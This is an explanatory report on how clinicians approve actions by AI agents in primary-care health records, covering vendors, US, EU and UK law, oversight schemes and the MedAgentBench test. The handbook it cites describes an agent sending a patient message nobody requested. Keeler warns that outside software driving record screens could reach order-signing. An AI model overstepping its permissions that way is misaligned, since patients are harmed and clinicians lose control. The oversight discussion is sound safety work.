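# Clinician approval of AI agents that act on electronic health records in primary care

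## AI agents in the primary care record and what approving their actions means

Primary care is the part of medicine that people turn to first and keep returning to. Family doctors, general practitioners, nurse practitioners and community clinics treat everyday illness, manage long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and keep track of vaccines and screening tests. A doctor often looks after well over a thousand people but sees only a small fraction of them on any given day, so much of the work is done between visits, on a computer.

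That screen shows the electronic health record, also known as the electronic medical record (from here on, "the record"). It holds a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. Staff also act through it. For example, a doctor orders a blood test in the record, and the laboratory picks up the order from there. Each clinician has an inbox in the record for patient messages, test results, refill requests and staff tasks. Patients send their messages through a portal, a website or app tied to the record. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, cites a large analysis in which patients' portal messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Among patients who sent any messages, the average rose from 2.2 a year to 5.4.

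Clinics also use the record to find care gaps, meaning recommended care that it shows as overdue, such as a screening test or a blood test for diabetes. For years, clinics have used fixed rules to list these gaps, and someone then had to follow up on each one. AI agents can now do some of that follow-up, and the main safeguard is that a clinician approves what they do. What approval involves varies a lot by task.

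### Writing text and taking action

The first generative AI tools in the record mostly wrote text. A drafting tool, for example, suggests a reply to a patient's message and stops. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can use software tools, such as those that read or change a patient record. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the trade association of record vendors, describe the steps as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes, stops or hands the task to a person. In their example of a referral for colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel), a drafting tool might write the scheduling message. An agent could find the eligible patient, check the required information, make contact, offer appointment times, book one and send the preparation instructions, with nobody involved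 unless it flagged a problem.

Others use the word "agent" more loosely. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* that agents "take some action", and counts "creating a summary to review" as an action. By that standard, many products that only produce text are agents. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of an online handbook for academic medical centres, distinguishes systems that suggest a course of action from systems that execute it. That distinction is more useful for the question of approval, because the clinician is still the one who acts when a system only makes suggestions.

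Much of what agents do in primary care falls between suggesting an action and carrying it out. A queued action is an order, message or record entry that the agent has prepared and that takes effect only when someone signs or sends it. Formally, the clinician still acts. But a doctor who follows a suggestion has to find the test, select it and enter it, and can reconsider at each step. Approving a queued order takes one click, so the doctor has to do any thinking before that click.

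### Three forms of authorisation

Under *per-action approval*, the usual arrangement for clinical work, a clinician reviews and accepts each proposed action before it takes effect. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, says in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that AI there can recommend and prebuild orders, but a clinician "must click 'accept'". He attributes this limit to regulation, liability and culture, and says the models could already do more. The record vendor Oracle Health sells an agent that also works this way. It listens to the visit and drafts orders for the physician to review, according to *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* (Becker's Hospital Review).

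*Advance authorisation* means that a clinician sets limits beforehand and the agent acts within them without asking each time. Vakili, interviewed in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, describes a version of this. Vakili tells the agent what to do, and it follows a patient's home readings, such as those from a continuous glucose monitor, contacts the patient and carries out the plan, including medication changes that would otherwise wait three months for an appointment.

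With *review after the fact*, the agent acts first and a person checks all or a sample of its actions later. PSQH's *Why Your AI Should Be Talking to Patients You Don’t See* reports on WellSpan, a health system that uses an AI agent called Ana to phone patients. A nurse stayed on the line for the first 100 calls. After that, a nurse would review each of the next thousand calls within a few hours, which one WellSpan leader calls "the human on the tail".

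A better-known scheme, from Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, divides clinical AI into three generations. In the first, the human is "in the loop", meaning the AI suggests and the clinician verifies and then acts. In the second, the human is "on the loop", meaning the AI acts within defined bounds and the clinician reviews afterwards. In the third, which Singh calls "agentic", the AI acts while people set guardrails and govern the system as a whole, without judging each transaction. This wording comes from an account by the analytics company Healthmonix of a physician-group conference in San Diego, where Singh spoke on a panel about agents on 28 May 2026. Lumeris' *APG Spring Conference 2026* (2026) lists the conference.

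"In the loop" means per-action approval. "On the loop" combines advance authorisation with review after the fact. It helps to distinguish authorisation from review because a clinic can easily have one without the other. It might set careful limits but never read the logs, or read the logs every week for an agent whose limits came from the vendor's default settings. Singh's "agentic" generation also relies on advance authorisation, with checks on the system's overall performance. The "agentic" label is narrower than the definition of an agent used here, which also covers software that queues every order for a signature.

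The word "generations" suggests that approval fades as the technology matures, and in Singh's scheme the human role does shrink as the AI's authority grows. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* instead requires more human approval as the potential harm of an action grows, however capable the model. Its authorisation table requires explicit approval of every action when an agent places orders or changes the medication list, but an agent that sends messages to a clinical queue may run without any approval. Yale New Haven Health makes a similar distinction. Its chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, says in *Kill switches, guardrails* that every clinical decision tool needs a human in the loop, whereas administrative agents that beat their benchmarks may run on their own with periodic audits.

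*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* also sets three conditions for relying on later review. Staff must be able to reverse the actions easily, there must be too many to check individually, and the clinic must have a reliable way to spot unusual actions before they cause harm. The first and last conditions are easier to judge with an invented patient as an example.

### One patient, five steps

A 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has an appointment on Thursday. Her last HbA1c, a blood test of average glucose over two or three months, was fourteen months ago, and guidelines generally call for at least two a year. Her record also shows no colon cancer screening, although US guidelines lowered the starting age from 50 to 45 in 2021, as Healio (2024) notes in an interview. The clinic's AI agent works through Thursday's patient list overnight. The clinic uses per-action approval for anything that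 reaches a patient or a laboratory.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it would change | Who approves | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags two care gaps | Age, diagnoses, lab results, procedure history | Adds two flags to her chart | Usually nobody | Yes, by dismissing the flag |
| Prepares a visit summary | Notes, results, medicines, recent messages | Nothing, until a clinician copies it into a note | The clinician who relies on it | The text, yes; a decision based on it, perhaps not |
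| Drafts a message to her | The two flags, her language and contact details | Her portal, when someone sends it | The clinician or nurse who sends it | Only until she reads it |
| Queues an HbA1c order | Past results and open orders | The laboratory's work list, when someone signs it | A clinician with the right to order tests | Yes, until the blood draw |
| Assigns a nurse a task | The flags and the staff list | The nurse's inbox | Often nobody | Yes, minus the time already spent |

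Someone should check whether the flagged care is really overdue and whether it applies to the patient. "No screening on file" means only that the agent found no record of one. She may have had a normal colonoscopy eight years ago in another state, which would cover her for ten years, and the only record could be a scanned letter outside the procedure history the agent searched. A specialist may have measured her HbA1c in the spring at a laboratory that doesn't send results to this clinic. To find out, a person has to read the scanned documents or ask her. Hardly any clinic would require a signature for a flag, which changes nothing by itself, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* likewise requires no approval for reading data. But every later step depends on those two flags. If the colonoscopy flag is wrong, the summary, the message and the nurse's task will be wrong too, and a doctor who sees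 the same claim in all three may well take it as confirmed.

**The visit summary.** The clinician has to compare what the summary says with the record, which is tedious but possible. Omissions, where something important is left out, are much harder to catch. Suppose a patient wrote through the portal in September that she had noticed blood in her stool, and someone answered and closed the message. A summary without this information would still read well, but the bleeding means she needs a diagnostic work-up rather than a routine screening test. Checking every sentence of the summary won't reveal the omission. The clinician would have to reread the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

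The draft message tells her that she is due for a diabetes blood test and colon cancer screening, and offers to post her a stool test kit. Whoever sends it should check that it is going to the right person in a language she reads, that both statements are true, and that the offer suits her. Given the September message, the offer doesn't suit her. Once she has opened the draft as sent, the clinic can only send a correction. A needless reminder would worry her a little, but a negative result from the kit could persuade her that the bleeding is nothing.

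Before signing an order for an HbA1c test, the clinician checks that the patient and test are right, that nobody has already ordered it, and that the result will be meaningful for this patient, since a recent transfusion or some kinds of anaemia can distort it. The record may also have changed since the agent read it, a problem that *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls action on stale data. If the agent read the record at two in the morning and a specialist's result arrived at nine, an order that was sensible at two may no longer be sensible when the doctor signs it at noon. Approving it properly means checking the record as it stands at noon. The direct harm from a mistaken order would be small, a needle stick and a bill, but signing any order also means that a result will arrive in the inbox and somebody will have to act on it.

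The agent creates a task asking a nurse to call the patient about screening options. The nurse needs to know why the call is needed and whether the clinic's protocols let a nurse settle the matter without the doctor. The most likely failure is that the task goes to a nurse on leave while the doctor believes the screening gap is being handled.

Roberts and Kowalczyk consider care-gap outreach a sensible early use of agents, partly because many of its actions are reversible. For this patient, the flags and the task can be reversed, and so can the order until the blood draw. The message, which is the step that reaches her, cannot be reversed.

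None of these checks is difficult, but there are too many of them. Thursday's list has twenty patients, each with a summary, a message and an order that need a clinician's judgement. At one minute each, the sixty approvals take an hour, and a minute is not long enough to find a scanned letter. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that a person who approves an order in under five seconds is technically in the loop but isn't exercising meaningful oversight. Clinicians are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

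### The same patient under the other two forms

The clinic could switch to advance authorisation for the blood test. Its medical director would write a rule telling the agent to order an HbA1c test for adults with type 2 diabetes who have no HbA1c result from the past six months, no open order and no recent transfusion. Clinics already let nurses work from similar standing orders. Nobody would review this woman's order individually. The director would use clinical judgement to set the rule, its exceptions, its expiry date and the situations in which the agent must stop and ask. One person can read a rule slowly, once, which is an advantage over sixty hurried approvals. But a mistake in the rule affects every patient it covers, and a rule about laboratory results will miss a message about bleeding unless somebody thought to include such messages.

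When review happens after the fact, the agent might send its messages at eight in the morning and a nurse might read a sample at four in the afternoon. Sampling is a good way to detect a recurring fault in the agent, but it does little to protect a particular patient from an isolated error. Suppose the agent sends 400 messages a week and the nurse reads 40, chosen at random. If a fault affects one message in twenty, the nurse has nearly a nine-in-ten chance of reading at least one bad message in the first week, and the clinic can then fix the agent. But if the only error that week is the kit offered to this one patient, the nurse has a one-in-ten chance of reading that message, and by four o'clock the patient has probably read it already.

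Both forms depend on the log of what the agent did. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that an agent's steps happen too fast for anyone to watch, so people have to supervise it through the log. An ordinary audit entry, which shows who opened which chart and when, isn't enough for this. The reviewer in this case would need to see every step, including which fields the agent searched for a colonoscopy, what it found, and what it did next.

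### What record vendors now offer

Epic, the largest record vendor in the United States, has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). It sells ready-made assistants called Art (for clinicians), Emmie (for patients) and Penny (for billing), and more than 300 organisations use its AI summaries. Epic's director of AI, Sean McGunigal, described the agent most like the invented clinic's to Becker's Hospital Review. It goes through a chart, finds that the patient is behind on vaccines, and can notify the patient through the portal. His description doesn't include a clinician checking the finding before the patient is notified.

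In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, a platform on which health systems build, run and monitor their own agents. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026), staff assemble an agent in a visual builder without writing code and give it local policies and reference material. Early adopters were using the platform by August 2026, and Epic plans a wide release in 2027.

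The first of these AI agents work in hospitals. Advocate Health has agents that summarise a patient's history for inpatient pharmacists and prepare charts for infusions, and Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) calls these agents autonomous. ECU Health in North Carolina uses agents to summarise charts for transfer nurses and for discharge planning. According to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), ECU Health credits the transfer agent with saving about 20 hours of chart review a week and with no hallucinations (invented content) since launch. The reliability of that zero depends on how thoroughly anyone checked for them. Most of these agents produce summaries for a professional to read, which is very different from messaging a patient at home.

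Agent Factory also changes who decides which actions need approval. The person who builds an agent, who may now be on a hospital's own staff, chooses whether it queues an action or carries it out. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, told MedCity News (2026) that health systems build within Epic's existing guardrails and controls, and that a new tool sometimes goes from concept to deployment in days or weeks. That is quick, given how much testing an agent can involve. Before UC San Diego Health let an AI system phone patients about colonoscopy preparation, its staff ran more than 500 test calls, analysed how the system could fail and had nurses try to break it, Healthmonix reports. Adam Farren, who runs the rival record company Canvas Medical, approves of Epic's direction but told MedCity News that hospitals aren't ready for it. He would have them start with narrow agents, which leave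 less room for error.

Epic is opening the record to other companies' software. In October 2026 it launched Connectors, which lets its agents, including those that customers build in Agent Factory, look things up and perform tasks in outside applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic plans to let outside agents connect to the record in 2027, but its head of third-party relations, Antonia Papajani, did not specify which clinical functions they would reach (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). At the same event, Epic's Seth Howard said that patients and health systems, not Epic, decide which applications connect. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on the panel, pointed out that developers who can't get a function through an official connection have a reason to use software that operates the record's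 screens directly. Those screens include the one for signing orders, so the clinic has to make sure that the account such software runs under cannot sign them.

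## What laws, professional bodies and researchers say a clinician must approve

Denying an agent access to the signing screen also makes legal sense, because health systems generally let only licensed people order tests and prescribe medicines. Far fewer laws cover what those people must do before they sign. Legislators and regulators wrote most existing rules for software that gives advice, and Roberts and Kowalczyk say US policy is still catching up with "systems that act rather than advise".

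### The FDA's test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and some software counts as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted certain decision-support software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January, explains which products qualify. A product has to meet all four of these criteria:

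- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

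The last criterion comes close to defining a proper check. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who the software is for and what information it uses, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. One FDA example of a failure is a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram but doesn't make clear what it took from the record or which variables mattered most. For the invented patient with diabetes, a colonoscopy flag that met this standard would show that the agent had searched her procedure history but not the scanned letters.

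Her other flag is nearly identical to one of the FDA's examples of software that isn't a device, which reminds a clinician that a diabetic patient needs an HbA1c test, based on the patient's diagnosis and the date of the last test. Software that advises the patient directly does meet the definition of a device, although the FDA, under separate policies, chooses not to enforce the rules for some products. An agent that follows a continuous glucose monitor, like the one Vakili described, also meets the definition.

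Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. The FDA connects this to automation bias, which gets worse under time pressure and can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared. The agency also considers how automated the software is. The National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe many situations in health care. The FDA's own examples are mostly emergencies such as stroke and sepsis, and for routine uses the agency assumes a clinician who is "expected to have sufficient time and training". It considers the urgency of the decision but not the number of approvals waiting, although a long queue also leaves a doctor short of time.

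The guidance is also non-binding and addressed to developers, so it doesn't oblige clinicians to review anything. As for evidence, the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A company can therefore supply all the recommended information without measuring whether doctors read it or whether it helps them catch errors.

A queued order fits this framework reasonably well because it can be treated as a recommendation awaiting a signature. If the agent signed the order itself, it would be hard to argue that the software wasn't replacing the clinician's judgement. Vendors therefore have a regulatory reason to require a signature, whether or not the clinician considers the order carefully before signing.

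### California and Texas

Under California's *AB 3030* (California Legislature, 2024), which took effect in January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave both out if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. According to the Medical Board of California (2024), which can discipline physicians who break the rule, late amendments added this exemption for written messages and limited the law to clinical information.

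The law doesn't define a review. A nurse who reads the draft to the invented patient and presses send has probably met the requirement, even without opening the patient's chart and finding her September message about blood in her stool. The patient then receives an unsuitable offer of a stool kit, with no notice that software wrote it. The message would have carried that notice if the agent had sent it by itself. Exempting reviewed messages from the notice makes sense if review reliably catches mistakes, but the law doesn't require clinics to check whether it does.

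California went further on 30 September 2026, when the governor signed a law on AI in clinical decisions. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a bill-tracking page, reproduces the law in full. It will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, since California bills usually take effect on 1 January of the following year. Clinics will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when AI output informs their care. They may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. The law exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, including reminders and notices that a record has changed.

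Much depends on the word "independently", which the law doesn't define. Suppose a medical director writes a rule for HbA1c orders and the agent places one without a clinician reviewing it. The clinic could say that the director ordered the test and the agent carried it out, as a nurse follows a standing order. A licensing board could answer that no licensed person made a decision about this patient. Until a board or a court settles the point, a Californian clinic has a good reason to keep per-action approval for orders. The ban on directing unlicensed staff could also apply to an agent that assigns a medical assistant work that needs a nurse's licence.

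The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. They must stay within the scope of their licence, tell patients about the AI, and review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Civil penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. In *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, the Texas Academy of Family Physicians tells its members that the law will affect them even though AI in health care wasn't its main subject.

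The Texas bill originally required practitioners to check all information from the AI "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before it entered the record. Legislators removed that wording. The enacted law has no explicit duty to verify accuracy and doesn't require review before entry, so doctors have to look to the medical board's standards for both. The law also ties the review duty to diagnostic uses, and it isn't obvious whether an overnight list of care gaps is a diagnostic use, a scheduling aid or a bit of each.

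### The EU's delayed oversight rule

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that the overseer must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse that output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

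These duties suit agents better than the FDA's test does, because they include stopping a system and reversing its actions as well as judging its advice. They don't require approval of each action, so a clinic could plausibly comply with firm limits, a log that somebody reads and a working stop button. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for prescriptions. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

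None of these duties binds a primary care agent yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments delaying the high-risk rules were in force by 29 July 2026, days before the main rules were due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Medical devices belong to the later group, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. An agent that adjusts insulin would probably count as a medical device, but one that only books appointments probably wouldn't. Cooley attributes the delay for stand-alone systems mainly to late technical standards, which are supposed to turn general duties like these into requirements a developer can test. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to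 the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Who is liable in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and what British doctors must approve is mostly a matter of negligence law. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept their actions. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains how a group of legal experts applies these tests to AI. The care required depends on the profession, the task and the situation. A clinician could be found negligent for not understanding a tool or not overseeing its output properly. A radiologist might also be found negligent for refusing, without a logical reason, to use a system that is good at finding tumours.

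The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, says a doctor who rejects good AI advice may face a claim, while one who accepts bad advice may become the "liability sink" for a fault in somebody else's product. Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors* reports on the society's 2026 study of the problem. In the society's case study, a 69-year-old woman taking the blood thinner warfarin had recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Based on her blood tests, her practice's AI system recommended a higher dose, and her GP agreed. A week later she was in hospital with a bleed that required surgery and intensive care. She then brought a claim against the GP.

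This was per-action approval, and the patient still came to harm. The society uses the case to argue that the developer should share the liability. It wants Parliament to make developers strictly liable for defective AI, so that a patient wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It has an obvious interest in that outcome. But the case also shows that the GP needed to consider the patient's illness before approving, because an illness like hers can strengthen the effect of warfarin. The GP was in a position to do this whether or not the software could.

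A patient's negligence claim may fail if the GP reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong. The patient could try to sue the developer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act covers defective products, and Clyde & Co doubts that software on its own counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is looking at whether to change the Act's definition of a product.

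NHS policy doesn't resolve this. NHS England tells practices in its guidance on AI transcription tools that they "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI. Pulse notes that these tools tend to count as lower risk because they don't make autonomous decisions. That reasoning would not cover an agent that acts on the record. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, was still drafting its guidance on AI liability when the society published its study.

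Clyde & Co advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is sensible for a difficult diagnosis, but a clinician couldn't do it for sixty queued actions in a morning. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026), a legal scholar at Oxford, would shift some of the burden to institutions. Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to rely on AI only when an institution has validated and endorsed it and when they can understand its individual outputs well enough to judge them. In Berz's view, better average accuracy isn't enough, partly because averages can hide harm to minority groups. Berz also shows that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information under its control, which gives clinics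 and vendors another reason to keep the agent's log.

In a negligence case, a court judges one decision after something has gone wrong. It can find that a GP should have questioned a warfarin dose, but negligence law doesn't require a practice to find out beforehand how often its GPs would question such a dose.

### Proposals for matching approval to risk

Some researchers have tried to settle these questions in advance by sorting tasks into levels. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) ranks medical language models by what they may do. At L0 a model explains medical topics in general terms, at L1 it extracts and summarises patient data, and at L2 it makes recommendations. L3 covers "agents under human supervision", which can plan and use software tools but may only queue actions for explicit review. The paper's example is an agent that gathers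 earlier results, drafts an order and leaves it for sign-off.

The scale ends there, so it doesn't cover advance authorisation or review after the fact. Its main purpose is to match the tests a tool must pass to what the tool can do. A summarising tool needs tests of whether its statements match the source, while an L3 agent also needs tests of whether it uses its tools safely and leaves a usable record of its actions. Ye and colleagues stress that the unsolved problems of each level carry over to the levels above. These problems can be serious even at a low level of autonomy. The greatest danger to the invented patient comes from an L1 summary that omits her bleeding.

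A different scheme sorts tasks by risk, in four tiers that run from administrative work (R0) to time-critical care (R3). This separates tasks that a scale of autonomy would group together. An agent with access to the record could book an appointment or queue an insulin change, but a booking mistake usually does no more harm than a wasted trip. To place a task in a tier, somebody still has to know how often the agent gets it wrong. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found research largely confined to benchmarks and controlled tests, so for now a clinic would often have to guess the error rate.

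The table shows how one autonomy scale, one scheme based on potential harm and one law apply to the agent's five steps from Thursday's list. The California entries are a plausible reading of a law that no court has interpreted.

| The agent's step | Level in Ye and colleagues | Approval in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* | California's AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags two care gaps | L2, a recommendation | None for reading the data | Clinician must be free to disagree |
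| Prepares a visit summary | L1 | No entry for summaries | Probably exempt as documentation |
| Drafts a message | L3 if it waits for someone to send it | A clinician signs off | A reminder is exempt; advice that needs clinical judgement isn't |
| Queues an HbA1c order | L3 | A clinician approves each order | A licensed person must decide |
| Assigns a nurse a task | Off the scale if nobody reviews it | Optional | Allowed, if the work is within the nurse's licence |

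Laws, professional bodies and researchers are all strictest about the HbA1c test order, although a mistaken test would do the patient little harm. They are less strict about the summary and the flags, where her more serious problems begin.

Roberts and Kowalczyk want health systems to assess the whole sequence instead, asking whether an agent completed the right workflow, took only permitted actions, followed the right policy and handed over to a person when it should have. That means deciding which tools an agent may call, which systems it may change, what must be true before each action and what should make it stop. Their example is prior authorisation, in which a clinic asks an insurer for permission to provide treatment. If an agent submits a request that nobody has read and the insurer refuses it a week later, somebody has to be responsible for the refusal and hear about it in time to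 act. They write for record vendors, whose products would supply many of these controls. Still, they have identified a real weakness in approving steps one by one, because the invented patient's doctor could approve every step without ever checking the colonoscopy flag that the steps were based on.

### Approving every action

The first argument for having clinicians approve every action is that testing can't cover everything an agent might do. An agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed beforehand, so, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, people have to judge its actions as it takes them. Requiring approval means that a clinician checks an order before it reaches the laboratory, when a mistake is still easy to correct. The clinician may also know something that isn't in the record, such as what the patient said on the phone yesterday. Someone must also be accountable for the result.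 Software has no legal personality, and patients can reasonably expect that a person who could lose their licence has agreed to their treatment. Even Roberts and Kowalczyk, who favour agents, say that agents have so far demonstrated capability but not reliability.

A common concern is that clinicians become less attentive as they approve more recommendations. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a clinician who has approved 200 in a row without incident and will read the next one less carefully than the first. By this reasoning, clinicians check a more reliable agent less carefully, so its rare mistakes are the most likely to be missed. To slow the review, the handbook recommends that the screen show the agent's reasoning, the clinic set an expected review time, and managers track how often clinicians reject a proposal.

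According to the handbook, a rejection rate near zero may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It could equally mean that the agent is nearly always right. A clinic can tell which only if it knows how many of the agent's wrong proposals its reviewers approve. Experiments on clinicians have tried to measure this miss rate.

Few supporters of requiring clinician approval for every action would demand a signature for a flag or an appointment reminder. Once they make exceptions, they too have to decide which actions matter enough to interrupt a doctor.

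### Letting agents act within limits

Those who prefer advance authorisation say that it makes better use of clinicians' limited attention, because they review one rule instead of rushing through sixty approvals. Software can then enforce part of that rule at any hour. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends SMART on FHIR, a technical standard that controls which parts of a record an application may read or change. An agent without permission to write to the medication list cannot alter it, regardless of its reasoning. The handbook compares this to an aircraft's autopilot, which works within fixed limits and hands back control when it goes outside them. A clinic could also add a circuit breaker that pauses an inbox agent if it starts sending an unusual share of messages to an unexpected destination.

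Waiting for a clinician can also harm patients, which is why Vakili wants an agent to change medication between appointments. Regulators have begun to allow some of this, through Utah's prescription pilot and the FDA's clearance of a product called UpDoc. However, Deans (2026), in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, reports that Syed Mohiuddin, head of healthcare at the AI company Anthropic, expects the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk. Mohiuddin, who was giving a personal view, said that there are several steps between answering questions and acting, including checking whether the system has enough reliable information and how it responds when a user steers it towards a particular answer.

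Critics reply that limits on an agent only cover the problems people anticipated. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent authorised to route messages. It finds a result that seems to need follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. Restricting the agent's access would keep it out of the medication list, but wouldn't stop it from sending a bad message if the clinic has given it permission to send messages. Errors can also spread beyond the clinic. A prior authorisation agent's mistake is in the insurer's system before anyone at the clinic sees it, and the handbook treats the delay between action and discovery as the main measure of danger. It still makes individual review optional for low-risk requests of this kind, which suggests strong pressure to get through a high volume of requests.

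Liability is unsettled too. If a rule for HbA1c orders contains a bad exception, the fault might lie with the director who wrote it, the clinic that adopted it or the vendor whose agent misapplied it. When a clinician approves each action, the patient's lawyer can at least identify who approved the order.

### Not counting on approval

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, make the most thorough case against relying on the reviewer. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. People get used to saying yes, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill and the feel for the situation they need to spot mistakes. The psychologist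 Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add a newer worry, that careless approvals could teach later versions of an AI that poor work is acceptable, because developers often train AI on human feedback.

A family doctor who has accepted the agent's visit summaries for two years may no longer be quick at reading a long record, a skill needed to find omissions. If review seldom catches errors, a signature does little for the patient and mainly determines who gets sued, as the Medical Protection Society fears.

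Much of the evidence for this argument comes from other fields, such as software development and essay writing. A programmer supervising an agent may have to review thousands of lines of new code, whereas a doctor checking one HbA1c order has a single small decision to make. Checking summaries or a long queue of approvals is more like the programmer's task. Clinicians also have professional duties and could lose their licence, which might make them more careful, but this has yet to be measured.

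Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight, which they consider critical because agents can do costly and irreversible things. They want developers to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. Developers would deliberately slow reviewers down at important decisions and design screens that help them catch up on what the agent has been doing. Employers would train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them through the reviewing work and make sure they keep using their clinical skills.

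Replacing approval with other safeguards would still leave a clinic relying on people who can get tired or complacent, because somebody has to write the limits, read the logs and decide when to stop the agent. A reviewer who catches half of an agent's mistakes is worth having, provided the clinic knows that half are missed and plans for them. Remedies such as rotating reviewers are harder in a small practice, because rotation needs a second qualified person and a surgery with two doctors may not have one to spare.

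## Tests of agents on simulated and past records

How many errors a reviewer has to catch depends on how often the agent is wrong. Researchers usually measure the agent's error rate without a reviewer, either by having it work in a simulated record, where a bad order can't harm a patient, or by running it on past messages and cases for which doctors have already decided the right answer.

A simulated record is working record software loaded with de-identified patient data. The agent receives a task in ordinary English and a list of the requests it can send to the software. A GET request reads data, and a POST request adds data, such as an order. Both follow FHIR, the data standard that the large record vendors support. When it finishes, a grading program checks whether the agent found the right fact or made the right change.

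### MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first test of this kind for language-model agents. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks, and its record holds 785,000 entries for 100 patients, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. Five of the ten task types require only reading the record, such as finding a patient's age or latest magnesium result. The other five may require changing it: noting a blood pressure, requesting a referral, treating low magnesium, treating low potassium, or ordering an overdue HbA1c test.

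The HbA1c task closely matches the invented patient with diabetes. It runs like this:

1. The task gives today's date and a patient's number. It asks for her last HbA1c result and its date, and for a new order if that result is more than a year old.
2. The agent sends a GET request for her HbA1c results.
3. The server returns them as structured data. The agent has to pick the latest one and compare its date with today's.
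4. If the result is too old, the agent sends a POST request containing an order with the right test code. If it isn't, the correct action is to order nothing.
5. The agent reports the value and date and declares the task finished. The grader then compares its answer and any order with the correct ones.

The agent has eight rounds to do all this. The invented patient's last result is fourteen months old, so an agent that ordered the test for her would pass.

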